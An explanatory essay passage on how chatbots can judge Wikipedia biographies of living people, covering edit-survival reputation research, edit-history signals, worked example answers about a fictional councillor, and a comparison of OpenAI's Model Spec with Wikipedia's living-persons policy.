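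The calculation fails if one editor controls the page. If that editor restores the claim nine times out of ten, each reader's chance of permanently removing it falls from 30% to 3%. The claim then survives ten readers about 74% of the time, and it would take 117 readers to bring that down to about 3%. If the editor always restores it, the claim survives any number of readers, so its age is not evidence that it is true.

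Readers may also make the same mistake. If all ten trust a citation without opening it, they will all miss a false claim. In the extreme case where they either all catch it or all miss it, ten readers are no better than one, and the claim survives 70% of the time.

Even independent readers who can edit freely mainly catch false statements, not true but selective ones like the sentence about Farrant's committee.

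### Reputation from text that lasts

*A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia* (Adler and de Alfaro, 2007) scores editors by how well their edits survive. An editor gains reputation when others keep the text they added or the way they reorganized a page, and loses it when others quickly undo the work. The amount gained or lost depends on the size of the contribution and the reputation of the person who keeps or removes it.

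The system was tested on the French and Italian editions of Wikipedia. On the French edition, other people quickly undid 5.7% of all edits by registered editors, but 23.9% of edits by those with low reputations. The score was therefore a useful warning about new text, although about three quarters of the edits by low-reputation editors, many of whom were new, were not quickly undone.

Adler and de Alfaro also argue that the quality of a long-surviving contribution is "essentially proven", because every later editor has in effect voted for it. Their test shows only that editors whose past work lasted tend to write text that lasts, which would also be true of an editor who successfully defends a slanted page. Volunteers judged the quality of some Italian contributions, but only short-lived ones.

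The system could even strengthen such an editor's position. To keep good editors from being afraid to remove spam, Adler and de Alfaro designed it so that editors with high reputations risk little when they fight newcomers. An established editor with a grudge would have the same protection. Someone who opened an account to correct their own biography would start with a low reputation, and lose even that if the established editor reverted their edits.

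Counting edits predicted survival almost as well, but Adler and de Alfaro warned that using the count as a measure of reputation would reward pointless edits. Wikipedia's extended confirmed protection has this weakness because it depends only on an account's age and number of edits.

### Signals from the edit history

A chatbot that fetches a Wikipedia article usually receives only the text. Its developer could also supply facts about how editors produced that text, and the model could take these into account.

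| Signal | What it may indicate | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the sentence | Many people have had a chance to object | On a little-read page, perhaps nobody looked |
| Repeated reverts | Editors disagree about the sentence | One side may be removing well-sourced criticism |
| Editor concentration | One person chose most of the words | Most short biographies have one main author |
| Page protection | Administrators have dealt with trouble there | More editors may now be watching the page |
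| Talk-page dispute | What each side objects to and which sources it cites | Silence may mean that one side gave up |

These signals describe how people wrote a page, not whether it is right, and they are likely to produce many false alarms. Suppose 2% of biographies are seriously slanted, and a combination of signals appears on 60% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 10,000 biographies, the signals would flag 120 slanted ones and 980 fair ones. A chatbot that told users to distrust all 1,100 flagged pages would be wrong about roughly 89% of them.

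A model would do better to use the signals to decide when to search further. Checking 980 fair biographies more carefully than necessary takes some time and computing power, but it doesn't mislead anyone. The talk page may be the most useful place to start, because editors in a dispute often link to the newspaper reports that support each side. The model can then read those reports instead of guessing from the number of reverts.

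The edit history can also reveal circular sourcing. If a claim was added to the page before the newspaper article cited for it was published, the model should look for an earlier source.

### Choosing the words of the answer

After weighing its sources, a model still has to write an answer that people can use. If it only warns that "some information may be disputed", readers can't tell which sentence to doubt or why. The model can be more specific in several ways, and it can combine them.

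A model can attribute a claim to whoever made it, such as a rival candidate, rather than to the last website that repeated it. It can give the claim's date, so that an accusation from 2015 does not read like news. It can also separate events that people can check, such as "Auditors criticized the committee in 2020," from labels that express a judgment, such as "controversial." If a label is important, the model should attribute it to whoever uses it.

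If reliable sources disagree, the answer should specify what they disagree about. Two newspapers may agree that a politician met a lobbyist but disagree about what was discussed. Calling the meeting "alleged" would cast doubt on the part nobody disputes.

Before mentioning an accusation, the model should search for its outcome and for the subject's reply. It should try words such as "cleared", "acquitted", "appeal" and "correction", not just "controversy". If it finds nothing, it can report that it found no outcome, which is different from saying there was none.

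A model should decline to repeat a claim when it isn't sure enough, and the more harm a mistake would do, the surer it should be. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, no answer earns zero, and a wrong answer loses one point. The model should then answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. If a false accusation loses nine points, the model should be more than 90% sure before making one. With only one report and four copies of it as evidence, the model should not assert the allegation about the gift under either threshold.

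When a model attributes an accusation to a rival, it asserts only that the rival made it, which can be certain even when the accusation is probably false. But readers may remember the accusation and forget who made it, so some rumors are not fit to repeat even with attribution. The model can leave out such a rumor and still answer the rest of the question.

### The same biography written twice

Suppose Farrant's Wikipedia article now calls her "controversial" and says she favored a property developer, and two other websites have copied the article. The local paper, the Wexcombe Courier, reported both the auditors' criticism and the clearance in 2020. In 2023 it reported that a rival had used an election debate to accuse Farrant of favoring the developer, and that she had denied it. No other coverage of the accusation exists.

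A resident asks a chatbot who Farrant is. A poor answer would be:

> Odile Farrant is a controversial Wexcombe councillor. Auditors criticized her for careless record-keeping, and several sources report that she favored a property developer. Some of this may be disputed.

This answer repeats the label as a fact and blames Farrant personally for what the auditors said about a committee. It leaves out the clearance and treats one article and its two copies as several sources. The last sentence sounds cautious but corrects none of this. A better answer would be:

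> Odile Farrant is a councillor in Wexcombe. In 2020, when she chaired the planning committee, auditors criticized its record-keeping but cleared all its members of wrongdoing, according to the Wexcombe Courier. I found little other independent coverage, so this is not a full account of her work.

This version states the audit's findings without hedging because the newspaper reported both and nobody disputes them. Its only hedge is about a real gap in the evidence. It omits the accusation about the developer, which is based on a rival's remark and would take up a large part of such a short biography.

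If the resident asks specifically about the developer, leaving out the accusation would be unhelpful. The chatbot could then answer:

> In a 2023 debate, a rival candidate accused Farrant of favoring a developer. Farrant denied it. The Wexcombe Courier reported the exchange, but I found no investigation of the accusation and no published evidence for it.

An editor could also argue that the audit, which concerns record-keeping from years ago, doesn't belong in a three-sentence biography at all. The biography includes it because the sources contain little else about Farrant, and a model with more material should probably give it less space.

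### What OpenAI and Wikipedia require

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer (OpenAI, 2025). Under this ranking, a hedged answer is better than no answer only if it is right. Since that is uncertain in advance, the choice also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the next, which the ranking doesn't specify.

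One of OpenAI's examples resembles a contested biography. A user asks why one company wants to buy another. In the answer OpenAI approves, the model describes what reports suggest, separates this from its own guess, and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejects an answer that states the motive as fact and one that dismisses everything as speculation.

The table compares the October 2025 rules with Wikipedia's living-persons policy as of May 2024.

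| Issue | OpenAI's Model Spec | Wikipedia's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly supported claims | Search further, hedge or say so; omit uncertain details that aren't essential | Remove contentious ones immediately |
| Labels | On sensitive topics, avoid subjective terms unless quoting or citing a specific source | Avoid contentious ones unless reliable sources commonly use them |
| Conflicting accounts | Describe significant views in proportion to their acceptance and the evidence | For a well-reported allegation, state that it exists and include the denial |
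| Omissions | Do not deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding | Seriously consider omitting unproven accusations of crime against people who aren't public figures |

The two sets of rules have different priorities. Under OpenAI's guideline on uncertainty, models should consider the consequences of a wrong answer for the user. A wrong answer about Farrant could do the user very little harm and Farrant a lot. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI lists inaccurate and damaging information about a person as a risk, but Wikipedia instructs its editors much more directly.

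OpenAI's rules are also easier to override. The guideline on uncertainty has the lowest level of authority, so a user can override it without saying so explicitly. A request for a blunt, one-line verdict on a councillor might be enough. Outside developers can change the default of objectivity, which is useful for a debating app but risky if users don't know about it. The rule against withholding information applies only to deliberate omissions, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that never retrieved the report of Farrant's clearance.

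But a chatbot shouldn't simply adopt Wikipedia's policy. An encyclopedia can leave out an accusation because no one has asked about it, while a chatbot may face a direct question from someone who has already read the accusation elsewhere. OpenAI also tells its models not to avoid a subject just because it is controversial. The second answer about the developer follows that rule and includes the denial, as Wikipedia's policy would require for a well-reported allegation.

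The October 2025 version has since been revised. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for biographies because a question such as "Why did Farrant help the developer?" assumes that she did. OpenAI also acknowledged in 2025 that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so the rules are evidence of what the company wants, not of what its chatbots do.

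### Whether doubt helps people bury criticism

If chatbots call a claim "disputed" whenever somebody denies it, a powerful person who wants to hide true criticism can weaken it with a denial and a few reverts on Wikipedia, without disproving it. A chatbot that described a well-sourced study as merely one side of an argument would presumably have helped the firms and sockpuppets that worked on AGRA's page.

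A model should mention a person's denial but hardly change its confidence, because guilty people deny accusations too. If 95% of guilty people and 99% of innocent people would deny a particular accusation, a denial multiplies the odds of guilt by about 0.96. A claim that was 99% probable is still about 99% probable afterwards, so the model should state the claim plainly and add the denial in a clause. Evidence that comes with the denial, such as a receipt or a court ruling, should be weighed separately.

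Counting sources could also undervalue investigative journalism, which often starts with one newspaper. A model can avoid this by judging how strong each report is instead of assuming that all reports are equal. If a newspaper publishes authenticated bank records, its report might multiply the odds by 100 instead of 4. That would raise a 10% probability to about 92%, far higher than one ordinary report and any number of copies could raise it.

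This reply depends on whether the model can tell a documented investigation from a confident rumor. Models will sometimes fail to, and some true criticism will then sound weaker than it should. This harm is smallest when the answer describes the evidence, because readers can judge for themselves whether bank records are convincing.

### Whether other sources are any better

A model that gives Wikipedia less weight has to give other sources more. For a little-known politician, those may be a campaign website, a partisan site made to look like a local newspaper, or Grokipedia, which cites blacklisted sources more often than Wikipedia does. Suppose 90% of the claims in Wikipedia's short biographies are right, compared with 70% on the next available site. Replacing Wikipedia with that site would triple the error rate, from 10% to 30%.

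This objection defeats any general rule against using Wikipedia for living people, but a model can still check particular sentences more closely. It can start from the article and read the sources it cites, which are often better evidence than the article or its competitors. It can also give less weight to a contested sentence without discounting uncontested facts such as the subject's date of birth.

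A model can't always read the sources a Wikipedia article cites, because local newspapers may have closed or may charge for access. In that case, it should generally use the article for uncontentious facts and tell the user that the answer relies mainly on it. It should leave out a serious accusation if it can't find adequate support elsewhere.

### Gaming the signals

Once campaigners know which signals a chatbot uses, they can try to fake them. If the chatbot gives more weight to old text, they can insert a claim and wait. A politician's friends can start an edit war over an accurate paragraph if the chatbot gives less weight to text that has been reverted. The accounts that promoted David Woodard already made dozens of harmless edits to look like ordinary newcomers.

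Dong and colleagues tested how well copy detection resists coordinated falsification. In a simulation with 25 other sources, even 1,000 falsifiers that only copied one another could not make the software accept a single false answer. But six were enough when they copied only half of their other answers and made up the rest at random, which made them look independent. Four were enough when they copied most of their other answers from an accurate accomplice.

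Some defenses make these campaigns harder. Designers can build a reputation system in which splitting the same work among several accounts earns no extra reputation. In the simulation, falsifiers of the last kind needed more than 700 sources to plant five false answers instead of one, but a campaign against one person may need only one false answer.

The more reliable protection is to limit what a fake signal can achieve. If reverts only make the model search further, the politician's friends gain nothing by starting an edit war over an accurate paragraph, because the search will find the reports that support it. Faking those reports is harder than faking an edit history, though the Pravda network shows that some people are willing to try. A model also shouldn't treat a lack of warning signs as proof that a page is fair, because careful campaigners avoid leaving any.

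### Who ranks the sources

Wikipedia's editors argue about source ratings in public. A chatbot's developer could make a similar decision privately and apply it to millions of conversations the same day. A newspaper that criticized the company might lose its influence without learning why. Even an honest ranking would give a few employees great influence over whose account of a politician's career people see.

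The objection is strong, but a developer can't avoid ranking sources. Its choice of training data and search engine already favors some publications, and models have shown preferences for particular publishers without any explicit list. Refusing to write down a ranking would leave these preferences in place and make them harder to criticize. The passage on objectivity in OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to use "reliable sources" but doesn't explain how to identify them, so someone or something else has to decide which sources are reliable.

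It would be better for developers to limit their power to rate sources and show how they use it. They could publish their criteria and a record of changes, let outside researchers test the effects, and give publications and the people described in answers a way to appeal. They could also judge individual claims where possible, so that a good report from a low-rated newspaper still counts. Users could choose to see other sources, although that might also let them filter out everything they dislike.

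In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it does not want control of AI concentrated in the hands of a few, and presents its published rules as part of the answer. Publishing the rules lets outsiders criticize them, but OpenAI still decides what the rules are. An appeals process can also fail quietly, as Grokipedia's did when it stopped reviewing suggested edits for about five months.

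Openness also makes gaming easier, because campaigners can use a detailed list of signals to learn what to fake. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the principles, the source ratings and the reasons for them, but show some technical details of copy detection only to independent auditors. People would have to trust the auditors on those details, but they could still see why a chatbot gives one newspaper more weight than another.
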